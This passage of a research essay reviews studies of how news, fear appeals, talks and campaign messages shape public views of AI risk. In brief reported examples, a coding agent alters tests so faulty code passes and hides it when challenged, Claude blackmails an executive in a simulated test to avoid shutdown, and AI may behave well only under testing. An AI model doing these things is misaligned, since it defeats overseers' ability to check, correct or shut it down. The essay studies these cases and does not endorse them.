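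Counts of news stories partly support him. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected online articles published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to find 12,385 that described harms from AI and to sort the harms by type. In the United States, 37% of these articles dealt with social, economic or environmental harms, 31% with malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20% with failures and dangers of AI systems themselves. The last type includes both extinction and chatbots whose safeguards break easily, so the share for extinction must be lower than 20%. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which used different categories, put existential risk at about 7% of coverage.

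These figures don't fit the common impression that the media had focused on long-term danger, an impression repeated in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion pieces. But the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only the articles that were free to read, about one in six of those they sought, and many of the newspapers that lawmakers read have paywalls.

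Shares also cannot show whether one kind of story displaced another. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a month on harms from AI, 90 of them about present harms. Extinction then becomes news, and the total rises to 300. The share about present harms drops to 70%, but the number of those stories has risen to 210. To find out whether the extinction warnings displaced any stories about present harms, a researcher would have to estimate how many there would have been without the warnings. The weeks around the May 2023 statement offer a chance to try, because the warnings came in a burst, although interest in AI of every kind was rising at the time.

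Lawmakers have not obviously neglected present harms. Biden's order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, supports the critics' case better. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with the rest. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later called fears about human existence exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers from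 nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Funding for work on present harms also continued, at least at first. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. Foundations take months to approve a grant, however, so these decisions may reflect priorities set before the extinction warnings.

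This evidence is thin, and most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents broke into real companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review published in September, still treats the question as contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

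Some people who worry about extinction have the opposite complaint. The LessWrong reply argues that "safety" had become a dirty word to the Trump administration and many in Congress because they associated it with AI ethics campaigns, and that this made it harder to get a hearing for extinction risk, though this is one observer's impression of Washington. A commenter on the same page said that people with only a passing interest may add one worry to another, but committed members of either camp often dismiss the other's concerns. Those committed members write the opinion pieces and brief lawmakers, and few of them are likely to have been among the volunteers on Prolific.

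## Fear or hope: an experiment with 1,200 Americans

Hoes and Gilardi varied which danger people read about. Writers must also decide how frightening to make a danger sound and whether to describe a way to avoid it. Psychologists have studied these choices since the 1950s, mostly by warning people about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. The communication researcher Kim Witte published one of the leading theories, the extended parallel process model, in 1992.

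### When fear leads to action, and when to denial

In Witte's model, someone who receives a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If she finds it trivial or irrelevant, she ignores the message and never considers the remedy, as *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library*, a project on sleep apnoea, explains. If the threat worries her, she then judges whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).

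If she is confident on both counts, she tries to reduce the danger (danger control). If she thinks nothing would help, she tries to reduce her fear instead (fear control). She may avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who keeps texting at the wheel and persuades himself that he can do it safely.

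The table applies the model to four invented people who have read the same article about an AI catastrophe.

| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Tries to reduce the danger | A nurse believes that AI could help someone make a deadly virus, and that compulsory testing would prevent it. She writes to her senator. |
| High | Low | Tries to reduce the fear | A programmer believes that AI could escape human control, and that no government can stop the race. He decides the forecasts are hype and stops reading them. |
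| Low | High | Little or none | A teacher thinks a regulator would do a good job, but for her AI is mainly a homework problem. She would tell a pollster that she favours a regulator, and do nothing else. |
| Low | Low | Little or none | A shopkeeper thinks dangerous AI is science fiction and regulators are useless. He turns the page. |

The programmer's reaction is the most worrying one for campaigners, because the warning convinced him and still made him less likely to act. A warning can easily make people feel more threatened and less able to do anything about it. When a company's chief executive says that the technology could be catastrophic and that competition leaves him no choice but to build it, he gives listeners a reason to be afraid and a reason to think that nothing can be done. Some campaigners, including Trippenbach and colleagues, suspect that extinction is an especially bad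 subject for warnings because people avoid thinking about death.

Unlike testing a cellar for radon, acting on AI depends mostly on other people, so efficacy here is largely a judgement about whether a government could and would regulate AI companies.

### How well fear appeals work

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Those who received the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which would move an average person to about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) left out attitudes and found an effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour, using 158 comparisons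 with 19,736 people. The second result adds little independent support, because the later analysis reused more than half of the earlier one's samples and added only 15 comparisons.

Both teams also looked at whether the message told people that a response would work or that they could carry it out. The figures are effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Analysis and type of information | Messages that included it | Messages that did not |
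|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues: either type | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín: the response works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín: the reader can do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the response works roughly doubled the effect, while telling them that they could do it made no difference. That is mildly encouraging for anyone writing about AI, since readers can do little about it alone. But only one of the 84 papers in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis varied self-efficacy alone, so there is little evidence for the second finding.

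Because the messages in these studies also differed in other ways, Bigsby and Albarracín ran a cleaner test on 19 comparisons in which everyone received a strong fear appeal and only the information about efficacy varied. People who were told that the response would work, with or without encouragement that they could do it, scored 0.79 standard deviations higher than those who were told nothing or the opposite. This is much larger than the average effect of the frightening messages themselves, though it comes from only 2,166 people.

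Researchers still disagree about what happens when a frightening message offers no remedy. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without a remedy still had a positive effect, of 0.21, and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. A stricter analysis from 2013, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, supports the more pessimistic view. It included only the six experiments that had varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. In those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

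Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference. Averages can also hide defensive reactions, because a message that persuades some readers and repels others may have no effect on average. Participants in an experiment usually have to read the message, so researchers rarely see people avoid it by not reading further.

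Despite this dispute, *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes general agreement that telling people how they can face a threat helps.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared strong fear appeals with moderate ones and found no gain from the extra fear. The estimate came from 21 samples, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest gain or loss is still possible. They found that messages recommending a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, worked about twice as well as those recommending something people must keep doing. If the same holds for AI, a frightening article is more likely to get people to sign a petition than to campaign for a year.

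Most of these studies dealt with situations very different from AI. About four in five of the samples in each analysis concerned health. Participants in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis averaged about 23 years old, and those in roughly four in five samples answered within a day of seeing the message. More importantly, people who use condoms or quit smoking control the result themselves.

### The argument over fear in climate communication

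Climate campaigners have argued about using fear for years. Some think stories of collapse leave people feeling helpless, while others think hopeful stories let people assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. Under Witte's model, both could be right, because people need to believe in both the danger and the remedy.

Bigsby and Albarracín's results favour the sceptics of fear. Of the ten subjects they examined, environmental and social problems are the closest to AI, and they produced the weakest effect, at 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for cancer. An effect of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. However, only 11 comparisons covered these problems, and the messages may have been worse in other ways.

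A survey of 418 people in Britain suggests that the kind of fear may matter. The researchers measured ten emotions about climate change. People who felt fearful were more likely to support policies such as higher taxes on airlines, while people who felt dread were less likely to. If people feel dread when they see a danger and no way out, the model predicts this result. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the emotions, and people who already want climate policies may follow the news more closely and become frightened by it.

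### Three articles about AI catastrophe

Johanna Roniger compared fear and hope about AI in an experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. She probably ran the survey in the summer of 2023, since she had one summer for the project and took several questions from a poll from that year.

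Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article. She wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable. All three explained that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article put more weight on promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article started with fear and moved on to hope.

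The mixed article comes closest to the kind of message that should work best under Witte's model, because it combined a serious threat with reasons to think something can be done. The fear article described a threat without a remedy, so under the model it should push some readers into denial.

Afterwards, people rated the risk of an existential catastrophe and of other large-scale harm from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and estimated how likely each was within five and ten years. Roniger also asked whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and a six-month pause on some AI development, an idea that an open letter had popularised in March 2023. She then asked whether they intended to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months.

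| What people were asked about | Article with the largest effect | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | Fear, followed by mixed and then hope | The groups differed significantly |
| Federal agency for AI | Hope | All three articles beat the control group, but did not differ significantly from one another |
| Six-month pause | Fear | Fearful feelings went with more support, hopeful ones with less |
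| Reading or talking about the risk | Fear and hope | Both beat the control group significantly, but the effects were small |

The fear article's effect on perceived risk is the most convincing result. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article, though most of those readers still chose a lower rating. If the four groups had about 300 people each, the 95% interval for this 7-point gap is roughly 3 to 11 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The share who rated the risk extremely low was also a third as large among readers of the fear article as in the control group.

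Roniger's study can show that reading about the risk raised support for regulation, but it was too small to rank the three articles reliably. Although people who read the hope article gave the most support to a federal agency, the differences among the articles were small enough to be due to chance. With 300 people in each group, a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two articles had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance. A difference that size is more than half the average effect of a fear appeal in the meta-analyses.

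### Why the articles worked

Roniger also asked people what they had felt while reading, how credible they found the article and how well they thought regulation would work. She used the answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect comes from changing a particular feeling or belief.

Fearful feelings explained most of the rise in perceived risk. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which worked against that rise. Fear also went with more support for regulation, yet support was higher among readers of the hope article. Roniger's explanation is that these readers were more convinced that regulation would work and found their article more believable. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that people respond better when they hear that the remedy works.

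Roniger randomly assigned people to articles but not to beliefs, which weakens the mediation analysis. Someone who already wanted an AI regulator would probably also say that regulation works, whatever she had just read. So the hope article may have increased support by making regulation look effective, but the experiment can't establish that.

The pause is harder to explain with Witte's model. Fear increased support for a pause and hope reduced that support, though the fear article gave no reason to think that a pause would work. Perhaps people judge efficacy separately for each remedy. An article about progress in managing the risks could make a regulator look useful and a pause look unnecessary. Frightened readers may already believe that a pause would help, because stopping is an obvious response to danger. If this explanation is right, campaigns for a pause and for a regulator need different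 articles, and a hopeful article could help the campaign for a regulator but hurt the one for a pause.

The mixed article did not come first on any of the four subjects, although it followed the model most closely. There is little sign that the fear article produced denial. Its readers were less likely than the control group to dismiss the risk and more likely to want regulation. This agrees better with Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found that frightening messages without a remedy still work a little, than with the view that such messages backfire. The fear article's lower credibility might reflect a defensive reaction in some readers, or equally a sensible suspicion of an article that told only one side.

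People said what they would support or intended to do. Their answers committed them to nothing, and Roniger did not check what they did in the following six months.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Roniger asked readers to interpret her results cautiously. It was her first study of this kind, and she wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. She had not published the full dissertation when she posted her summary.

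Roniger measured ten outcomes: two ratings of risk, four estimates of likelihood, two policies and two intentions. Comparing each of the three articles with the control group on all ten makes 30 comparisons. Even if the articles had no effect, we would expect one or two of these to look significant by chance. The rise from 2% to 9% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the small effects on people's intentions to read or talk about AI could be.

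Roniger also used only one article for each emotion. A commenter on the forum pointed out that some other property of the articles could have caused the differences, and Roniger agreed. One article might have been clearer, for example, or had a better opening. Testing several articles of each type would show whether the results come from fear and hope or from these three articles.

In her replies, Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk in AI than others did but were less supportive of regulating it. A more frightening article seems unlikely to increase their support. They may doubt that regulation works, or dislike federal agencies in general.

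### What other studies add

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more when the story had an identifiable victim than when it relied on statistics. The comparison between stories is better evidence than the overall rise, which may partly reflect what people thought the researchers expected. The study tested stories about harm, not remedies, so its result helps writers make readers worry but not convince them that anything can be done.

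*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) examines support for legal rules on AI using a Bayesian network, a method for mapping which survey answers depend on which others. Knowing more about AI did not lead directly to support for such rules. Support depended largely on whether people thought existing European regulation was adequate. Roniger's study looked at a different belief. A person may need to think both that today's rules are too weak and that better ones would work. An optimistic article could strengthen the second belief while weakening the first, by suggesting that the problem is already being handled well. The survey can't show whether changing people's view of the rules would change their support.

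The essay *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* uses historical cases to examine collective efficacy, the belief that people can deal with a problem by acting together. This is closer to what AI requires than a smoker's confidence that she can quit. In the successful cases, people did not need to understand the technology. The harms were visible, and the means of controlling them were credible enough that people trusted the oversight. Oversight tended to fail when the harms were diffuse or politicians played them down. The essay's examples of weak regulation are the internet and financial derivatives.

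By that standard, American communicators start at a disadvantage, since most people in the CBS poll doubted the government's policy on AI. Verasight's respondents favoured strict rules despite their low confidence, but low confidence may matter more when people have to give up an evening to campaign, which none of these AI studies measured.

A proper test of the model would vary the threat and the remedy separately, as the six strict health studies did. It would need at least four groups, one for each combination in the model, and several articles for each group. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 610 people in each, or roughly 2,450 in total, about twice Roniger's sample. The researchers could also count how many participants wrote to their representatives when offered the chance.

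## Longer exposure: a public talk, a packet of articles and work under an AI manager

Reading five headlines or one article takes a few minutes. People can also form a view of AI at an evening lecture, over a long read, or after an algorithm makes a decision about them at work, and researchers have studied something close to each of these. The studies differ most in who served as the comparison and how soon afterwards participants answered the last question.

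| What people got | Date | People analysed | Compared with | Last question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour-long public event on AI and extinction | March 2026 | 89 | Their own earlier answers | Straight after the event |
| Seven to eight pages on the dangers of AI | January–May 2026 | 97 | Their own earlier answers | Straight after reading |
| A paid job that an algorithm seemed to assign, with expert comments to read | February 2023 | 1,502 | Workers with a human manager, or with comments about fashion | Four to seven days later |

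### An hour on extinction

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He summarised his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

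According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares argued that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody knows what goes on inside. He said training gives a system drives that only roughly match what people want. His example was a coding agent that is supposed to fix faulty software but instead changes the tests so that the software appears to pass. If the programmer objects, the agent sometimes does it again and hides it better. His remedy was to stop work on superintelligence (AI better than people at every mental task), either by ending the research or by locking down the computing hardware it needs. He thought this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The audience therefore heard both a threat and a way to prevent it, the combination that should work best according to the theory of fear appeals.

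Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carry on largely without outside interference. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, looks much bigger because people chose among seven ranges and the middle answer moved up by one range. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one after the event and 6 chose a lower one.

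The effect was largest among people who had heard little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| How much they had heard before | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

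It makes sense that arguments have more effect on people who haven't heard them before. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who found the talk startling might have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern.

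Self-selection is a bigger problem. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), the event listing, said that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Even the newcomers, who had heard little about the argument, started out about as worried as everyone else in the room, so the talk might affect a more typical newcomer quite differently.

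The newcomers also generally ended the evening with higher estimates than people who had known the arguments for longer. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by contrast, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. The two groups are hard to compare, but the Harvard result may mean that some of the newcomers' alarm would wear off once they had heard replies to the arguments.

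The lack of a control group matters less here than in most before-and-after studies, because little else could have changed people's minds within an hour. People may still have given the answer they thought was expected, though the survey's anonymity probably reduced that pressure. If more people had wanted to come than the hall could hold, Kestin and Soares could have assigned seats by lottery and asked those who missed out the same questions, as a control group.

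Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in showing that the talk worked. The figures are simple, and the paper reports the experts' fall and admits most of the weaknesses above. His interest is more of a concern in how the paper interprets the results. Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to gain somewhat more confidence than the others. The paper takes this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a listener swayed by a good speaker would feel more confident too.

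Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people supported the halt that Soares had proposed, or whether they meant to do anything about it. The closest question asked whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was already 93% and rose to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The probability question assumed that nobody would intervene, so it couldn't show whether hearing the proposal left listeners hopeful that governments would act or in despair.

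### Seven or eight pages of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether human-like words, such as saying that a model "thinks", change how people see AI. Paid American participants on Prolific, none with a background in computing, answered questions before and after reading a packet of articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Half of these packets used human-like wording and half avoided it, and the wording made little or no difference.

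To test whether one sitting can change opinions at all, the researchers gave a fifth group the "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Readers had to answer at least seven of nine questions about the articles correctly, and 97 out of 100 did.

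Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after reading the packet and reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if the packet changed people's answers than if it didn't. A value far above 1 supports a change, one far below 1 supports no change, and one near 1 is inconclusive.

The next table shows average changes on scales whose lowest and highest scores are four points apart. Where there are two figures, the first is for the packet with human-like wording.

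| Question | Doomsday packet | Language models | Recommendation systems | Bayes factor, Doomsday packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 | 147,324 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 | 37 |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 | 0.68 |

The first two results are strong. Doomsday readers became about half a point more negative on both questions, or an eighth of the scale, relative to the other groups, whose answers rose slightly. The much shorter gloomy article in the *Science Communication* experiment lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on daily life by a similar share of its scale. The questions and samples were different, but these results don't suggest that reading eight pages has much more effect than reading one.

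People became less likely to agree with statements about losing control of AI after reading about rogue AI, probably because the researchers used more extreme statements the second time. Before the reading, one statement was that people may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards, one was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among Doomsday readers.

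The packet may well have made people more worried about losing control, even though the before-and-after comparison was inconclusive. The Doomsday group differed by more than half a point from the two groups that read about recommendation systems, but by much less from the groups that read about language models. One of the language-model articles explained that nobody fully understands how these models work, and one of the later statements was nearly the same. Hou and colleagues didn't publish a statistical test of the Doomsday group against the others on this question, so it is unclear how reliable the difference is.

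Views on developers' responsibility barely changed, and the Bayes factor of about 0.3 is moderate evidence that the packet had no effect on them. But participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for mishaps such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and articles about catastrophe give little reason to change that ranking. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whom people would blame for a disaster.

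The fall in confidence in safety testing is easier to explain. The packet described a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within a day of its release, and warned that an AI system might behave well only while someone is testing it. This result matters to campaigners because independent review before release was so popular in Verasight's June survey. A reader who loses faith in tests might want stricter rules or decide that rules are useless. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policy, so their study doesn't show which reaction is more common.

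The participants were also younger than Americans in general (61% were under 40) and leaned Democratic. They knew that questions would follow each article, whereas people who came across the same pages online would probably skim them or stop reading.

### A decision by an algorithm

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University compared how reading about AI and being managed by it affected people's views. Reading had the larger effect, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

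The researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols. The workers then received a message saying whether they had got a $3 job, designed to be more attractive, or a duller one for $1, and that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had decided. In fact the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and everyone did the same work, reading eight short expert comments and judging their tone. Depending on the group, the comments were mostly hopeful about AI, mostly worried about it, or about fashion.

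Workers who thought an algorithm had chosen their job were less satisfied with it and put in less effort than workers with a human manager. But the two groups had similar views on using algorithms in government, whether or not they had got the job they wanted. Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect a decision about their own work with the question of who should decide on parole.

The comments had a clearer effect, though it was small on average. They shifted views more on using AI to allocate resources, such as food stamps, homeless shelters and inspectors to look for illegal building. Workers who read hopeful comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to allocate inspectors than workers who had read nothing about it, and those who read worried comments were 8 points less likely. The comments made little difference to views on parole and restraining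 orders, where support for AI was already lowest.

Sceptics who read hopeful comments became more favourable, and supporters who read worried ones became less so. The worried comments had little effect on sceptics. Hopeful comments had the larger effect overall, whereas in the *Science Communication* experiment the gloomy article did. Most of the workers had opposed using AI for these decisions from the start, so perhaps the warnings mostly repeated what they already believed.

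The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of personal experience. Nobody spent months under an algorithmic manager, and the worst that happened to anyone was missing out on two dollars. People who argue that the public is convinced by seeing a danger first-hand have far more alarming experiences in mind.

Columbia University's profile of Raviv says she found that information from "trusted, nonpartisan sources" can shift views on AI policy. All the comments in the experiment came from experts, so it also can't show whether the same words would have worked if an AI company had published them. The polls on companies' motives give some reason to doubt that they would have.

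Margalit and Raviv collected the workers' answers in February 2023, when only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT and Democrats and Republicans held much the same views on the subject. Margalit describes the chance to build a coalition across party lines as "perhaps only a temporary one". Republicans' reaction to Bernie Sanders's name in the Verasight survey suggests that the subject had become somewhat partisan by 2026.

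### What the changes had in common, and how long they lasted

In all of these studies, people changed their answers mainly on the subject they had just heard or read about. A talk on extinction raised estimates of extinction risk, and articles in which AI systems misbehaved lowered confidence in testing. But readers of the Doomsday packet gave much the same answers as before about whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and workers who disliked their algorithmic boss didn't turn against algorithms in government. Campaigners for a particular law would therefore probably do better to discuss that law than to rely on general alarm to build support for it.

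Only Margalit and Raviv checked whether a change lasted. Their final survey came four to seven days after the job, although the King's College London summary says "weeks later". They sent it under a different employer's name, so workers had little reason to try to please the people who had written the job. Some of the effect remained, which fits Baum and colleagues' results for a single article or video clip. More than a third of the workers had dropped out, but the results held up when the researchers assumed that the comments had no effect on those who left.

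Hou and colleagues asked their last questions in the same session as the reading. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares kept no names or contact details, which made the answers more honest but left no obvious way to ask the same people again. So it is unknown whether the newcomers, whose estimates had risen by 12 points on average, still held those higher estimates a month later.

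## What campaigners found when they tested their messages

Campaigners for stronger AI rules need people to sign, call or vote, so changing someone's answer on a questionnaire helps them only if it leads to action. In 2025 and 2026, two organisations tested which messages might do that, and both had a stake in the result. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public on the risks of AI, and Engagious, a research firm, was looking for a persuasive case for "safety guardrails". Organisations with a stake can still run fair tests, but they also choose the messages and the questions, and those choices affected both results.

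### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Two of the four people behind the Seismic paper work for the foundation. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues consider extinction a real danger and openly want a public movement for rules that would reduce it. They wanted to find out what that movement should talk about.

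On 20 and 21 October 2025, the campaigners surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels to find the messages most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. It forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings used in the Zurich experiments.

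Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and express the result as a percentage of its appearances. A message with 1,200 best picks and 700 worst picks would score about +14 points, and one picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

| Theme | Overall result | Who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strongest among people aged 65 and over |
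| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | Strongest among people aged 65 and over; women more than men |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Mainly Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive, but about zero without one unpopular message | People aged 35 to 44 more than others |
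| Extinction | Lowest average | Last or second-last in most groups, fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Extinction did badly as a theme in nearly every group, but it wasn't last in all of them. The paper's summary overstates this result by describing extinction as the weakest theme "across all demographics".

The method also shows only which messages did better than the others on the list. The study had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether the extinction messages made anyone more willing to act, even if they came last, or whether the jobs messages did, even if they came first. Roniger, who did have a control group, found that articles about an AI catastrophe increased support for regulation.

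The order also depends on which themes were tested. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning, had people rate 16 worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored well above the other 13, which were close together. None of Seismic's six themes covered these three. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because Clearer Thinking measured worry and Seismic measured persuasiveness, but Seismic's result shows only that jobs and children were the most persuasive of the six themes it tested.

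Three sentences are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", was so unpopular that it lowered the theme's average. A better sentence about extinction might have raised that theme's score, though probably not to the top. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style. For jobs and children, a plain statement of the risk worked better than a story or a claim that most people agree.

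The result for jobs has some independent support. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes a test in which American voters read statements that public figures had made about AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI works "against the working man" and serves a rich and powerful elite. It combines concern about jobs with resentment of the powerful, which Trippenbach and colleagues also found. In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

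Their focus groups found a problem with the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, so a message about jobs could alarm them into taking a course rather than getting involved in politics.

### Why extinction might be a poor message

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people might not respond to warnings about extinction.

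- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, and dismiss or avoid the reminder.
- **Poor intuition for exponential growth.** Suppose that AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that the limit doubles every six months. After five years it has doubled ten times, to 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. Someone who expects it to grow by an hour every six months would guess 11 hours, and would find a forecast based on the doubling absurd.
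- **Lack of personal reference points.** People remember information better and engage with it more when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so most people's closest reference is a film.

The paper acknowledges that these ideas come from research on other subjects and that it offers no direct evidence they explain reactions to AI. Its own results fit some of the ideas better than others.

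The explanation that people avoid thinking about death fits worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality. In the focus groups, people talking about children kept returning to Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, even though the subject upset them. The paper also argues that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That argument supports the explanation about reference points and counts against the one about death.

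The idea about reference points also has a problem, because people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs, and most of them are retired. The paper suggests they may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren. But if "personal" covers other people's lives, it becomes harder to say why it wouldn't cover a grandchild's death in a catastrophe. Perhaps it matters more whether people can picture the harm, which may be easier with job loss because most people know somebody who has lost a job.

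### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low, peaking in late May 2023, when researchers and executives published their statement on extinction. The British government's safety summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, and their peaks in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025 followed news of the deaths of a Belgian man, Setzer and Raine, respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose alongside those for "AI suicide".

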